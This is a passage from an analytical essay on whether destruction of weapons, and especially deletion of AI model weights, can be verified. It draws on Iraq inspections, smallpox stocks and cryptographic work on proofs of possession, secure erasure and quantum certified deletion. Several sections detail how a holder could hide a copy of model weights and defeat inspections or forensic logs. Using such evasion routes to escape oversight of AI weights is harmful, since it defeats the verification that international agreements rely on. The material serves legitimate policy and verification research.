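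Blix's commission published a long list of unresolved issues that March. It reported a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had not been destroyed and might still exist. The inspectors also had an Iraqi air force document showing that the air force had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than Iraq had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Blix had already warned the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that those 1,000 tonnes existed.

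Iraq offered to measure how much anthrax was in the soil where it said it had dumped it. Blix replied that even with a good measurement, the inspectors would still need to know how much Iraq had produced. The material balance used in nuclear inspections has the same requirement.

The inspectors returned to Iraq for less than four months and found no stockpile. That should have reduced their doubt, but perhaps not by much. Suppose an inspector arrived 90 per cent sure that Iraq had kept something, and the search had an even chance of finding it. By the formula for residual doubt, a search that found nothing would lower that only to about 82 per cent.

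After the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of more than a thousand people, searched for the weapons. Unlike the UN inspectors, it could go anywhere and read captured files, and many of the scientists and officials were in American custody. In its 2004 report, led by Charles Duelfer, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks of biological agent in 1991 and 1992, but it lacked the evidence to document this completely. The 10,000 litres of anthrax had very likely been gone for more than a decade when Blix's commission presumed that they might exist.

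Duelfer also reported that one reason Saddam Hussein had not tried harder to clear his name was that he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. This makes it harder to infer guilt from a holder's evasiveness, because an innocent holder may be content to leave its enemies unsure.

The survey group mentioned a small number of old chemical munitions that had turned up. C. J. Chivers reported in the New York Times in 2014 that American and Iraqi troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011. All of them dated from before 1991, many were corroded, and some injured the soldiers who handled them. They don't overturn the finding that Iraq had no active stockpile. But thousands of weapons were found only gradually, even though an occupying army had controlled the country.

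### Smallpox

The smallpox virus has something in common with both a weapon and a file. Laboratories can destroy vials of it with heat, but it also reproduces, so anyone with a single live sample, suitable cells to grow it in and the necessary skill can make as much as they like.

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared in 1980 that smallpox no longer existed in nature. This is one of the best-supported negative claims ever made about the whole world, and the virus's biology made it possible. Smallpox infects only people, it nearly always causes an unmistakable rash, and survivors do not remain carriers, so a chain of infection cannot stay hidden for long. Before certifying a region, the WHO required at least two years of active searching without finding a case.

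Suppose a team thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the disease was still spreading unseen in some region, and that a year of searching would detect it four times out of five if it was there. One year without a case would reduce the chance to about 5 per cent, and a second, independent year without a case to about 1 per cent.

Those searches could not detect virus in a freezer, because a frozen vial makes nobody ill. The WHO had to rely on laboratories to report their own stocks. It asked them to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by the mid-1980s only two declared collections remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. The Moscow collection later moved to Siberia.

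On 1 July 2014 a scientist clearing out a cold-storage room on the US National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found a box of six vials labelled as smallpox. They seemed to date from the 1950s, and tests showed that at least two held live virus. As far as anyone has established, people had forgotten the vials rather than hidden them, so for some 30 years the United States had unknowingly made a false declaration about its smallpox stocks. An honest holder of model weights could make the same mistake by forgetting a copy on an old backup tape.

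Even finding every vial of smallpox virus would no longer rule out its return. Scientists published the virus's complete genetic sequence, about 186,000 letters long, in the 1990s. In 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus with a slightly longer sequence, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. In the terms of the first section, destroying every token of the smallpox virus would leave a description of the type in public databases, from which a skilled laboratory might make a new token. The laboratory would still need equipment and DNA, and many DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences.

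### How much could be missing

Sceptics are right that inspectors cannot prove physical disarmament is complete. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in Russia but could not rule out that a bottle of Novichok remained. In Iraq, investigators established only after the 2003 invasion that the government had mostly told the truth about destroying its banned weapons in 1991.

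Residual doubt is the likelihood that the holder kept something. Inspectors must also estimate how much it could have kept. In Iraq, the UN inspectors were badly wrong about the likelihood, but they had a reasonable upper limit on the amount. Even if all their suspicions had been correct, Iraq would have had at most two of its imported Scuds, because the seller had counted the missiles. Iraq's imports of growth medium set a similar but looser limit on its anthrax. Some of the evidence came from people with no interest in helping Iraq, and some came from Iraqi documents that contradicted Iraq's declarations.

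The upper limit on what may remain in Syria is looser, as "unknown quantities" suggests. Inspectors have a list of somewhat more than 100 suspect sites, which they can shorten with each visit. The list may be incomplete, and weapons can be moved, as the missing cylinders near Aleppo were. But a destroyed shell cannot turn up at another site, so each shell that inspectors find and destroy leaves less to look for.

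Time also reduces the doubt about some weapons. Iraq's sarin was impure and spoiled quickly, so by 2003 any that remained from the 1980s would have been of little military use. Mustard agent lasts far longer, which is why some of the old shells still burned the soldiers who found them.

An upper limit in tonnes on how much chemical agent could remain hidden reassures an inspector who fears a chemical war, but it is nearly useless for ruling out an assassination. Physical disarmament therefore becomes harder to prove, and more like digital deletion, as the amount that matters gets smaller. A few grams of Novichok are enough to kill. One forgotten vial of smallpox could in principle start an epidemic, and the main remaining safeguards are the skill and equipment needed to keep the virus alive and grow it. A single remaining copy of model weights is enough to make more copies.

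## Why the holder of a file cannot prove that every copy is gone

State B's inspection of forty declared drives left its doubt almost unchanged, because State A would hardly list a drive that held a secret copy. State B might hope to do better with a cleverer check, such as surprise questions or software of its own running on the declared machines. But no check can help while State A controls everything that State B gets to see. The argument has four premises:

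1. State A has had the file in readable form.
2. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged and need not leave any trace that State B can see.
3. State B's evidence consists of what State A tells it and the condition of the devices that State A shows it.
4. A cheating State A can first copy the file to a device that State B never sees, and then do exactly what an honest State A would do.

It follows that whatever State B sees, it was just as likely to see it from a cheat as from an honest deleter.

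### The argument in symbols

Let *H* be the honest plan, meaning everything an honest holder does once the inspector arrives, such as wiping drives, answering questions and handing over hardware. Let *C* be the cheating plan, which is to copy the file to an unseen drive and then carry out *H*. Let *E* be the evidence, meaning everything the inspector sees and hears. The copying changes nothing that the inspector can observe, so for every possible body of evidence *e*:

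**P(E = e | C) = P(E = e | H)**

A check is a rule that takes the evidence and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its detection probability *d* is the chance of an alarm under *C*, and its false-alarm rate *f* is the chance of an alarm under *H*. Because the rule has only *E* to work with, and *E* is distributed identically in the two cases:

**d = f**

In plutonium accounting, the absence of an alarm multiplied the odds of cheating by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), where *d* is the probability of detecting a cheater and *f* is the probability of accusing an honest holder. With a file, *d* equals *f*, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the inspector's doubt doesn't change. A check that never accuses an honest holder therefore never detects a cheater. The inspector could raise *d* to 30 per cent by sounding the alarm at random 30 per cent of the time, but would then accuse honest holders just as often.

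Asking the holder a series of questions doesn't help the inspector. An honest holder's first answer depends on the question, the declared machines and perhaps chance. A cheat has the same question and machines and can make the same random choices, so it can give each possible answer with the same probability. The same reasoning applies to every later question, even if it depends on earlier answers.

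In the running example, suppose that State A copies the 2-terabyte file to a forty-first drive in March and locks the drive in a ministry basement. At 200 megabytes a second, this takes less than three hours. In June, State B's inspectors match forty serial numbers, read forty drives from end to end and watch a machine shred them. They also question engineers who have never heard of the forty-first drive. If State B thought in May that there was a 40 per cent chance of a hidden copy, it should still think so in July, because the inspection would have gone the same way without one. State B's estimate would therefore stay at 40 per cent even if State A had no hidden copy.

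State A couldn't do this with a missile, which it can't both hide and hand over to be cut up.

### The returned safe

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, explain the difference with a safe. Suppose someone locks a document in a safe, gives the safe to a recipient and keeps the key. If the recipient returns the safe intact, the sender knows that the recipient can't read the document, even if the key later becomes public. If the sender instead hands over an encrypted file, the recipient can send it back or delete it in front of witnesses and still have a copy, which they can decrypt once the key becomes public.

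Kundu and Tan (2022) point out in *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* that a certificate of deletion for an ordinary digital file can at most convince the sender that one copy was deleted. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) applies the same reasoning to a company that stores other people's data. The company can't prove that it didn't keep a secret backup, because nobody can detect the copying of ordinary digital information.

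State A is in a worse position than the recipient in either story. The recipient never had the key and the safe at the same time, so returning the safe was convincing because the recipient could not have read its contents or duplicated the locked box. State A, however, trained the model and has been using the weights for months, like a recipient who has had the safe open beside a photocopier. Returning the safe in that case would not prove that no copies of the document remained.

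### A file that the holder could never read

The argument fails if State A has never had the weights in readable form. *Provable Co-Owned Data Deletion with Zero-Residuals and Verifiability in Multi-Cloud Environment* describes a storage system along these lines, in which special hardware holds the encryption keys from creation to destruction. All computing on the data happens in *secure enclaves*, sealed regions of a processor meant to hide their contents even from the machine's owner. Users therefore have no local copies to keep.

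If State A had only ever held encrypted weights, destroying the only key would make every copy useless. State B would then have to account for one small object instead of every drive that might hold a copy.

For a leading AI model, the sealed hardware would have to be in place before training began. Barnett explains that developers typically train with many instances of the weights on different chips and save numerous *checkpoints*, snapshots of the weights at stages of training. Each instance or checkpoint is a copy, or nearly one, and if a single checkpoint were written to an ordinary drive, the holder could no longer prove that every copy was gone.

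Sealed hardware can also leak secrets. In a *side-channel attack*, someone recovers a secret from physical signs of a chip's work, such as its power consumption. Barnett notes that an AI developer might attack its own secure hardware this way and would find it much easier than an outsider would, because the chips are in its own building. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

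Even quantum encryption doesn't help State A after the fact. Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues (2021) note in a footnote to *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* that a recipient who gets the key before the deletion can decrypt the message and keep it, which they call unavoidable. The security definition that Broadbent and Islam use therefore reveals the key only after the recipient has produced the proof of deletion.

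A computer normally needs the weights in readable form to do arithmetic with them. The exception is *homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculation on data that stays encrypted but is still far slower than ordinary computing. Broadbent and Islam suggest that future work might combine it with provable deletion. The combination might one day help with models that have not been trained yet.

### Copying that leaves a mark

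Coiteux-Roy and Wolf begin their paper with a story about sailors who had nowhere safe to keep their belongings. The sailors tied their bags with a thief knot, which looks almost exactly like the common reef knot. A thief who opened a bag would retie it with a reef knot, and the owner would know it had been opened. To deny that copying leaves the original file unchanged, State B would need a similar way to tell from the file that it had been copied.

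An ordinary drive can be copied without changing the data on it, and criminal investigators depend on this to preserve evidence. They connect a suspect's drive to a computer through a *write blocker*, which, according to Portland State University's *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media*, lets read commands through and blocks commands to write, format or erase. *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Device* (2006), from the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs, reports that one commercial model met all four of the test's requirements. These included returning the data the computer requested and never sending the drive a command that would modify its data. State A can buy equipment designed to copy a drive without leaving a mark on it.

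A drive can still change while it is being copied through a write blocker. Portland State University warns that some solid-state drives rearrange their contents in the background even when a write blocker is in use. Many drives also count the hours they have been switched on and the amount of data read from them, so making a copy could raise one of these counts.

But State A reads the declared drives whenever it loads the model onto a server, so one more reading to make a copy would not stand out among hundreds. It could also copy the weights from a server's memory, or have the training program save the final checkpoint to an extra drive that State A does not declare.

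The known exception is information encoded in quantum states, which in general cannot be copied and which measurement disturbs. This exception does not cover the weights of today's AI models, which are stored as ordinary digital data.

### Evidence that the holder doesn't control

Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014) point out in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* that ordinary erasure programs return a single bit, success or failure, which the user has to trust. They consider this especially troublesome when the program runs inside a security chip whose code the user can't examine. State B would be in the same position if State A merely announced that it had deleted the weights. If State B read the forty drives itself, it would have much better evidence about those drives, but State A would still have chosen which drives to show.

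The argument therefore holds only if State B has no other source of information. An engineer who carried the forty-first drive to the basement, or a spy in the ministry, could tell State B about it. A cheating holder can imitate everything an honest one does in front of the inspectors, but it can't be sure that everyone who knows about the copy will stay quiet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for a wide range of claims.

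Very few people need to know about a hidden copy of a model's weights. Hiding one might take a single technician an afternoon, whereas a stockpile of nerve agent needs guards and drivers.

State B could also monitor the place where the weights are stored instead of searching for copies elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes monitoring every copy of a deployed model as difficult. One approach it considers promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and then to monitor that data centre closely. A perimeter record, like the one inspectors kept at the Votkinsk missile plant, would be evidence from this kind of monitoring. Barnett warns that the weights may have left before the surveillance began, so the record would have to start before there was a finished file to steal.

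A holder who wants to cheat also needs somewhere to keep the hidden copy. A proof of secure erasure can work for a small sealed device with a known amount of memory and no outside connection, because the device has nowhere else to store a copy. A state can keep a copy on a drive bought in a shop, which such a proof would not detect.

### Proving that a file still exists

It is much easier to support the claim that a copy still exists. Cryptographers have worked on this for years because customers of online storage firms want to know that their files are still there. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, lists reasons why a firm might mislead its customers. The firm could throw away files that customers rarely open and sell the space again, or hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation.

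The usual tool for proving possession of a file is a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same one. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) introduces *proofs of retrievability*, in which a storage firm proves that the customer could get the whole file back. In the simplest version, the customer picks a secret random key κ before handing over the file *F*, calculates the keyed hash r = h_κ(F), and keeps both. Later the customer reveals κ and asks the firm for *r*. If the firm answers correctly, it must still have the file, because it couldn't have calculated *r* before learning κ.

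Each key works only once, however, and the firm has to read the entire file for every check. Asking about random pieces takes much less work.

Suppose that State A has promised to *keep* its weights, so that investigators can examine the model if something goes wrong. The 2-terabyte file divides into 2 million blocks of 1 megabyte. The check could work as follows:

1. While State B has supervised access to the file, its computer picks 460 blocks at random and a random number, the *nonce*. It hashes the nonce together with those blocks and records the result, which is 32 bytes long. It repeats this 1,000 times, each time with new blocks and a new nonce.
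2. State A keeps the file. State B keeps only its list of questions and answers, which takes up about 1.5 megabytes.
3. On a day of its choosing, State B sends one set of block numbers and the nonce that goes with them.
4. State A reads those 460 blocks, calculates the hash and sends it back. State B compares it with the recorded answer.

State A learns neither the blocks nor the nonce until State B asks, so it can't work out the answer beforehand and discard the file. If it has lost 1 per cent of the blocks, each block in the question has a 99 per cent chance of being intact. The chance that all 460 are intact is 0.99^460, or about 1 per cent, so State B will catch the loss about 99 times out of 100. Ateniese and colleagues give the same result for a file of 10,000 blocks, and it hardly depends on file size. A loss of 0.1 per cent would escape a single check 63 per cent of the time, but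 ten in a row only about 1 per cent of the time.

A single missing block would almost certainly go unnoticed, so Juels and Kaliski store the file with an *error-correcting code*, extra data from which the holder can rebuild small missing pieces. A holder that has lost a lot will fail the checks. The code and the check data typically make the file about 15 per cent larger. In the scheme by Ateniese and colleagues, the customer attaches a small tag to each block before uploading it, and can then ask any number of questions without preparing them in advance. Each question and each answer is only slightly longer than a thousand bits.

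A holder that keeps passing proof-of-retrievability checks must be able to produce the file. *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability* (2012) describes the aim as showing that a server "knows" the contents or can compute them. The check doesn't reveal where the file is or who else has it, and it can't show that the number of copies is below any limit. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) mentions an extension that covers several replicas of the same file. State B could use something like it to check that State A has at least three copies, but it has no way to check that State A has at most three.

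### Retired models

A 2026 proposal would apply these methods to AI models that companies have withdrawn from service. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. Outsiders can't check that promise, and a company could delete an old model without anyone noticing.

Under the proposal, a company would register a fingerprint of the weights when it archived them, and would regularly publish a short proof that it still had the matching file. The weights would never leave the company, nobody would make a new copy, and the proof would reveal nothing about the contents. Storing a model of several terabytes would cost a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies, which is well under 0.1 per cent of the training cost.

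Under this proposal, a company could register a file of zeros instead of the model and keep that. It might not even need to store the zeros, because a computer with an empty drive could generate any block of them on request and pass a test like State B's. The proposed remedy is for an outside auditor to confirm that the registered file is the model.

The auditor needs to make that link only once, because the later proofs all refer to the same fingerprint. There is no such shortcut for deletion. If the company stopped publishing proofs, outsiders could not tell whether it had deleted the weights or had kept them and chosen to stop proving it.

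### Why failing a test proves nothing

If State B used the possession test to ask State A for the hash of 460 random blocks, a failure to answer would not prove deletion, because State A could fail to answer even if it still had the file.

An army recruit with perfect eyesight can fail an eye test on purpose, whereas a recruit who can't see the letters can't read them out. In the same way, a holder with the file can do everything that a holder without it can do, simply by ignoring the file. Let *K* be the set of responses open to a holder that has kept the file, and *N* the set open to a holder that has not. Then:

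**N ⊆ K**

A proof of possession requires a response in *K* but not in *N*, such as the correct hash. A proof of non-possession would require a response in *N* but not in *K*, and none exists. This holds for any question State B could ask, even with better cryptography than anyone has today. The situation changes only if keeping the file uses up something the holder needs to answer, such as the limited memory of a sealed device.

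### Logs, backups and forensic traces

Copying a file may well leave a trace in practice, even though it need not in theory. Computers record a great deal about what their users do, and companies catch employees who steal data, so an investigator might find the argument above too pessimistic.

Grier (2011), in *Detecting Data Theft Using Stochastic Forensics*, developed a method for finding traces of copying. File systems record when someone last opened each file and folder. On the version of Windows that Grier tested, copying a file didn't update its access time, but copying a whole folder updated the access times of its subfolders, because the computer had to list the contents of each one.

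In normal use, a folder's access time only moves forward, and people leave many folders untouched for months. Long after the copying, an investigator may therefore find that no subfolder has an access time earlier than a certain moment, and that many have access times very close to it. Grier calls this pattern a *cutoff cluster*.

Grier simulated two folders with 1,000 items each and about 100 random accesses a day, and copied one folder on day 200. On day 300, the cluster of access times from the copying was still clearly visible, although more than half of the files had been accessed in the previous two weeks.

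Grier also used the method in a real investigation of suspected theft. The suspect folder had a cluster from about 50 days earlier, containing more than 30 per cent of over 5,000 subfolders. A second folder had an even stronger cluster, caused by authorised copying. Three others had none in the preceding 180 days. Grier regards the absence of a cluster as strong evidence that nobody copied the folder, so forensic examination can sometimes support a claim that no copying took place.

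Grier's method worked in that case because the suspect did not own the computer, and the owner wanted the truth. State A owns the computers, so it could tamper with the records or reset the clock, possibilities that Grier's reasoning sets aside. Grier also notes that some versions of Windows came with access times switched off. The pattern depends on a folder having many subfolders, while a set of weights can be stored in a single folder. Searches and virus scans can also leave similar clusters of access times.

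If State A wipes its forty drives thoroughly enough to satisfy State B that they no longer hold the file, it also erases the access times that might have revealed copying. State B could insist on examining the drives before the wipe, but a careful cheat would have left the access times unchanged by copying the drives through a write blocker or taking the weights from a server's memory.

Logs have similar weaknesses. Unlike the paper charts at the German reprocessing plant, a digital log is a file on State A's computers, and a short program can rewrite it, although making it agree with every other record on the site takes more care. State A may not need to falsify anything, because a busy data centre constantly copies weights between drives, into server memory and onto backups, and the entry for a secret copy could look like thousands of routine ones. According to Barnett, even tamper-proof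 logs kept throughout training wouldn't prove that every copy is gone, because someone could still extract the weights through a side channel.

Searching backups and logs is still worthwhile, because cheats make mistakes and an honest holder may have forgotten a copy, as people forgot the smallpox vials in Maryland. A search is certain to fail only against a cheat who hides the copy competently.

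Suppose State B estimates a 40 per cent chance that a copy survives, made up of 20 per cent for a forgotten or badly hidden copy and 20 per cent for a well-hidden one. Its forensic team would find a forgotten or badly hidden copy four times out of five, but would never find a well-hidden one. Out of 100 cases, the team would find nothing in 84, of which 60 would have no copy, 4 would have a forgotten or badly hidden copy that the team missed, and 20 would have a well-hidden one. After a search that found nothing, the chance of a surviving copy would be 24 in 84, or about 29 per cent. Even if the team never missed a forgotten or badly hidden copy, the chance would be 20 in 80, or 25 per cent.

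## Two kinds of deletion that can be proven

An inspector can test for deletion only if keeping the file uses up something the holder needs to pass the test. Cryptographers have found two ways to arrange this. In a *proof of secure erasure*, the file takes up memory that the device needs to pass the test. In *certified deletion*, a sender encrypts a message in quantum states, and the recipient can use those states either to read the message later or to prove that it has become unreadable, but not both.

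### Filling a device's memory

Proofs of secure erasure began as a way to clean infected devices. Sensors, smart locks and other cheap connected devices are easy to infect with malicious software and often too weak to run programs that would detect it. An owner can remove the infection by overwriting the device's whole memory, but the malicious software might falsely report that it has done so. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to check that the memory has been overwritten. The owner's computer sends the device fresh random data as large as its memory, and the device returns a keyed hash of all of it (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025, *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*).

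Suppose State A declares a server with 8 terabytes of storage, enough for four copies of the weights, and claims that the weights are no longer on it. State B could check this as follows:

1. State B's computer sends the server 8 terabytes of random data, which the server has to write over everything it holds.
2. The last few bytes of the data serve as the key.
3. The server calculates a hash from the key and all 8 terabytes, and sends back the result, which is 32 bytes long.
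4. State B calculates the same hash and compares.

Eight terabytes is 64 trillion bits, so sending it at 10 gigabits a second takes 6,400 seconds, or about 1.8 hours. The server then has to read everything back to calculate the hash, which could take as long again. The drives may add further delay, since a single hard drive that writes 200 megabytes a second would need 11 hours to store the data.

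The key has to come last because a server that had it from the start could calculate the hash piece by piece as the data arrived, discard each piece and leave the weights where they were. State B's computer has the key from the start, so it can use this shortcut and doesn't need 8 terabytes of storage of its own.

The data have to be random so that the server can't compress them. Suppose the server's memory holds *n* bits and State A reserves *t* of them for something else. The remaining space can hold 2^(n−t) different contents, but State B could have sent any of 2^n strings, so at most one string in 2^t can be stored there. The weights would take up 16 trillion bits, but even if State A reserves just 100, its chance of still having all the random data is less than one in 10^30.

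The hash function itself might still allow a shortcut. Gil-Pons and colleagues point out that Perito and Tsudik argued for their method's security only informally, without specifying what properties the hash function must have.

Even so, the method has an advantage over reading all of a drive. If State B reads drive 17 and finds only zeros, the drive's control software might be returning zeros while the weights are still there. But the software can't return random data that the drive hasn't stored.

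State B has to know how much memory the device really has. A server can store data in its working memory and graphics chips as well as its drives, and many solid-state drives contain more storage than they report. If State A has hidden an extra 2 terabytes inside the case, it can store the random data and still keep the weights. The test program also needs some room. On the small devices that Gil-Pons and colleagues tested, the hash function alone took up about 600 bytes to 25 kilobytes. That is a serious gap on a device with 8 kilobytes of data memory, but far too little to hide a large AI model.

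A proof of secure erasure shows that a device filled its memory with random data, but it doesn't rule out a forensic laboratory recovering traces of what was there before, as Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. State B would therefore still want to shred the drives afterwards.

### Sending a short seed instead

Sending 8 terabytes to every server in a data centre would be slow, so later designs use a short random *seed* instead, from which the server generates the data that fills its memory. But a cheating server could then keep the weights, store the seed in place of the generated data, and regenerate whatever State B asks for on demand.

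In 2011 Stefan Dziembowski, Tomasz Kazana and Daniel Wichs found a way to make that cheat fail. Their method works like a spreadsheet in which the first cell contains a hash of the seed and every later cell contains a hash of several earlier cells. The server computes the cells in order and fills its memory with the results. Mathematicians treat the cells as points in a graph, with lines showing which cells depend on which, and call the results *labels*. State B then asks for the labels of randomly chosen cells and expects quick answers.

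A server that has deleted a label can recalculate it only from the labels of the cells the label depends on. If it has deleted those too, it has to recalculate them first. With a well-chosen graph, this takes either too much memory or too much time.

The proof uses a game in which a pebble on a cell means that the cell's label is in memory. A player may place a pebble on a cell only when every cell it depends on already has one, and may pick up pebbles at any time. The largest number of pebbles on the graph at once represents the memory used. If nobody can reach the requested cells in time with fewer than a certain number of pebbles, no server can answer State B with less than the corresponding amount of memory.

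This design can erase the whole memory, but the work grows with the square of the memory size. Going from 8 kilobytes to 8 terabytes multiplies the memory by a billion and the work by a billion billion. Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias found a much faster graph in 2014, but they could prove the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. On the 8-terabyte server, that would be 250 gigabytes, and the rest could easily hold all the weights.

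### A helper outside the device

The server under test can also pass with the weights still on its drives by using another computer. It could send the random data over a second cable to a computer in the next room, which would store the data, calculate the hash and send back the 32 bytes.

The usual defence is to isolate the device during the test, for example in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the radio signals of every other device nearby. Trujillo-Rasua objects in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) that determined attackers can get around jamming, and that jamming may be illegal on some frequencies. State B's inspectors have an easier job than the owner of a wireless sensor, because they could unplug every cable but their own and take the server to a shielded room.

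The alternative is to time the replies. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond of the question must come from less than 150 metres away. Trujillo-Rasua proved, in a simplified model of communication, that for any minimum distance, however short, some protocol can resist a helper that stays beyond it, but that no protocol can resist a helper that may be arbitrarily close. State B would therefore still need to look inside the case and the rack, however precisely it timed the replies.

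Bursuc, Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues later found a gap in the 2019 protocol. A cheating device could use earlier questions to work out which parts of its data no later question could reach, and discard them. The simplified model gave no way to measure how much memory this freed. Their 2024 paper presents what they describe as the first protocols of this kind with a formal security proof that does not assume isolation.

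In the simplest of these, State B first fills the device with random data, as before, and then sends a series of timed requests, each for one randomly chosen block. A device missing 10 per cent of the blocks would hold all the blocks named in 71 requests with probability 0.9^71, or about 0.06 per cent. This is consistent with the guarantee that Gil-Pons and colleagues give for 71 requests: at least 90 per cent of the memory has been overwritten, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error.

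To keep all the weights on the 8-terabyte server, State A would have to discard a quarter of the random data. Its chance of passing 71 questions would then be about one in 700 million. But a guarantee covering 90 per cent of the server leaves up to 800 gigabytes unaccounted for. That space could hold a 500-gigabyte version of the model, with its numbers rounded to a quarter of their length, which might work nearly as well. State B would need about 107 questions to reduce the chance of missing that version to one in a thousand.

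Another of the 2024 protocols replaces the random data with a short seed and a graph. The graph is *depth-robust*, which means that removing many of the cells still leaves a long chain of dependent cells. A device that has discarded labels has to recalculate them one after another along that chain, and adding processors doesn't speed this up. The device needs almost no spare memory to compute the labels, so they can fill nearly all of its memory.

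Timing is less useful for a server with large drives than for a small device. A solid-state drive takes about 100 microseconds to fetch a block, so State B has to allow at least that long for an honest answer. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, so a helper in the same city that kept the random data in fast memory might answer soon enough. Ordinary hard drives take several milliseconds, so the helper could be in another country.

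Gil-Pons and colleagues also timed seven of the protocols on three small devices, with a laptop a metre away as the inspector, connected by Bluetooth. They erased only 2 to 8 kilobytes, because erasing more risked overwriting memory that the running program needed. The table shows their fastest results for 8 kilobytes on the most powerful of the three devices.

| Design | What the inspector sends | Share of memory erased | Formal proof | Works without isolation | Time for 8 KB |
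|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data and keyed hash (2010) | As much data as the memory holds | All | No | No | 23.2 s |
| First graph design (2011) | Short seed | All | Yes | No | 1.9 s |
| Faster graph design (2014) | Short seed | 1/32 | Yes | No | 1.3 s |
| Random data and 71 timed questions (2024) | As much data as the memory holds | 90% | Yes | Yes | 29.7 s |
| Depth-robust graph and 71 timed questions (2024) | Short seed | 90% | Yes | Yes | 8.7 s |

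On the two weaker devices, which used a simpler Bluetooth module, sending random data was among the fastest methods, so none was best on all three devices. The first graph design did well on all of them because 8 kilobytes is too little for its quadratic running time to matter. These tests don't show how the methods would perform on a server a billion times larger.

The measurements also do not test the timing defence. The last design in the table took 6.6 seconds beyond the time needed to fill the memory, or about 0.09 seconds for each of the 71 questions, which is long enough for a signal to reach another continent and return. The experiment only compared running times, but a real deployment would need a much faster link to catch a helper.

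### What the inspector learns from a passed test

Suppose State A keeps the weights on a 2-terabyte drive inside the server. Before State B's test, a technician replaces it with a blank drive of the same size and takes the original out of the building. The server then passes the test legitimately, because its whole memory does contain random data. It would also pass if State A had copied the weights to a forty-first drive months earlier.

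A passed test therefore supports only the claim that this device did not hold the weights at the time of the test. State A can copy the weights back an hour later, so State B needs to seal or shred the device immediately.

The method can also support an inventory claim, but only if State B prevents State A from moving the file between devices during the test. If State B tested forty drives one at a time, State A could move the file from drive 39 to drive 1 once drive 1 had passed. State B would have to fill all forty at once or isolate each drive from the others once it had passed. Neither precaution would support the no-copy claim.

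### States that nobody can copy

The argument about State A also assumes that copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and certified deletion removes that assumption. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, and a machine can read it and write the same value elsewhere. A quantum bit, or *qubit*, can also be in a combination of the two, called a *superposition*. For example, a photon, a single particle of light, can be polarised horizontally to represent 0 or vertically to represent 1. A photon polarised at 45 degrees is an equal combination of both.

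The *no-cloning theorem* states that no machine can copy every possible quantum state. The proof is short. Write the two ordinary states as |0⟩ and |1⟩, and the diagonal state as |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Suppose a machine copies the ordinary states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is *linear*, which means that the result for a combination is the same combination of the separate results. If someone puts |+⟩ into the machine, it must therefore produce:

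**(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2**

Two real copies of |+⟩ would be:

**|+⟩|+⟩ = (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2**

These are different states, so a machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ fails on |+⟩.

Despite the theorem, anyone who knows which pair of directions a photon belongs to can copy it by measuring it along those directions and making another like it. Physicists call such a pair of directions a *basis*. The horizontal and vertical directions form the *straight* basis, and the two diagonals form the *diagonal* basis. Measuring a photon in its own basis gives the right value and leaves the photon unchanged. Measuring it in the other basis gives 0 or 1 at random and leaves it pointing in the direction that matches the result, so the original value is lost.

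### The message in one basis and the check in the other

Broadbent and Islam used this to build an encryption scheme that lets the recipient prove deletion. The sender encodes random bits in a row of photons, some in the straight basis and some in the diagonal basis, and doesn't reveal which are which. The bits in the straight basis hide the message, and those in the diagonal basis are used to check the deletion.

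Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, give a simpler version, which a row of six photons can illustrate. Suppose the sender wants to encrypt a single secret bit, 1, and prepares these photons:

| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | straight | diagonal | diagonal | straight | straight | diagonal |
| Value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
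| Purpose | message | check | check | message | message | check |

The three message photons have the values 0, 1 and 0. Their sum is odd, so the sender flips the secret bit from 1 to 0 before sending it. If the sum had been even, the sender would have sent the bit unchanged. The key is the list of bases. A recipient with the key measures photons 1, 4 and 5 in the straight basis, finds that the sum is odd, and flips the bit back to 1.

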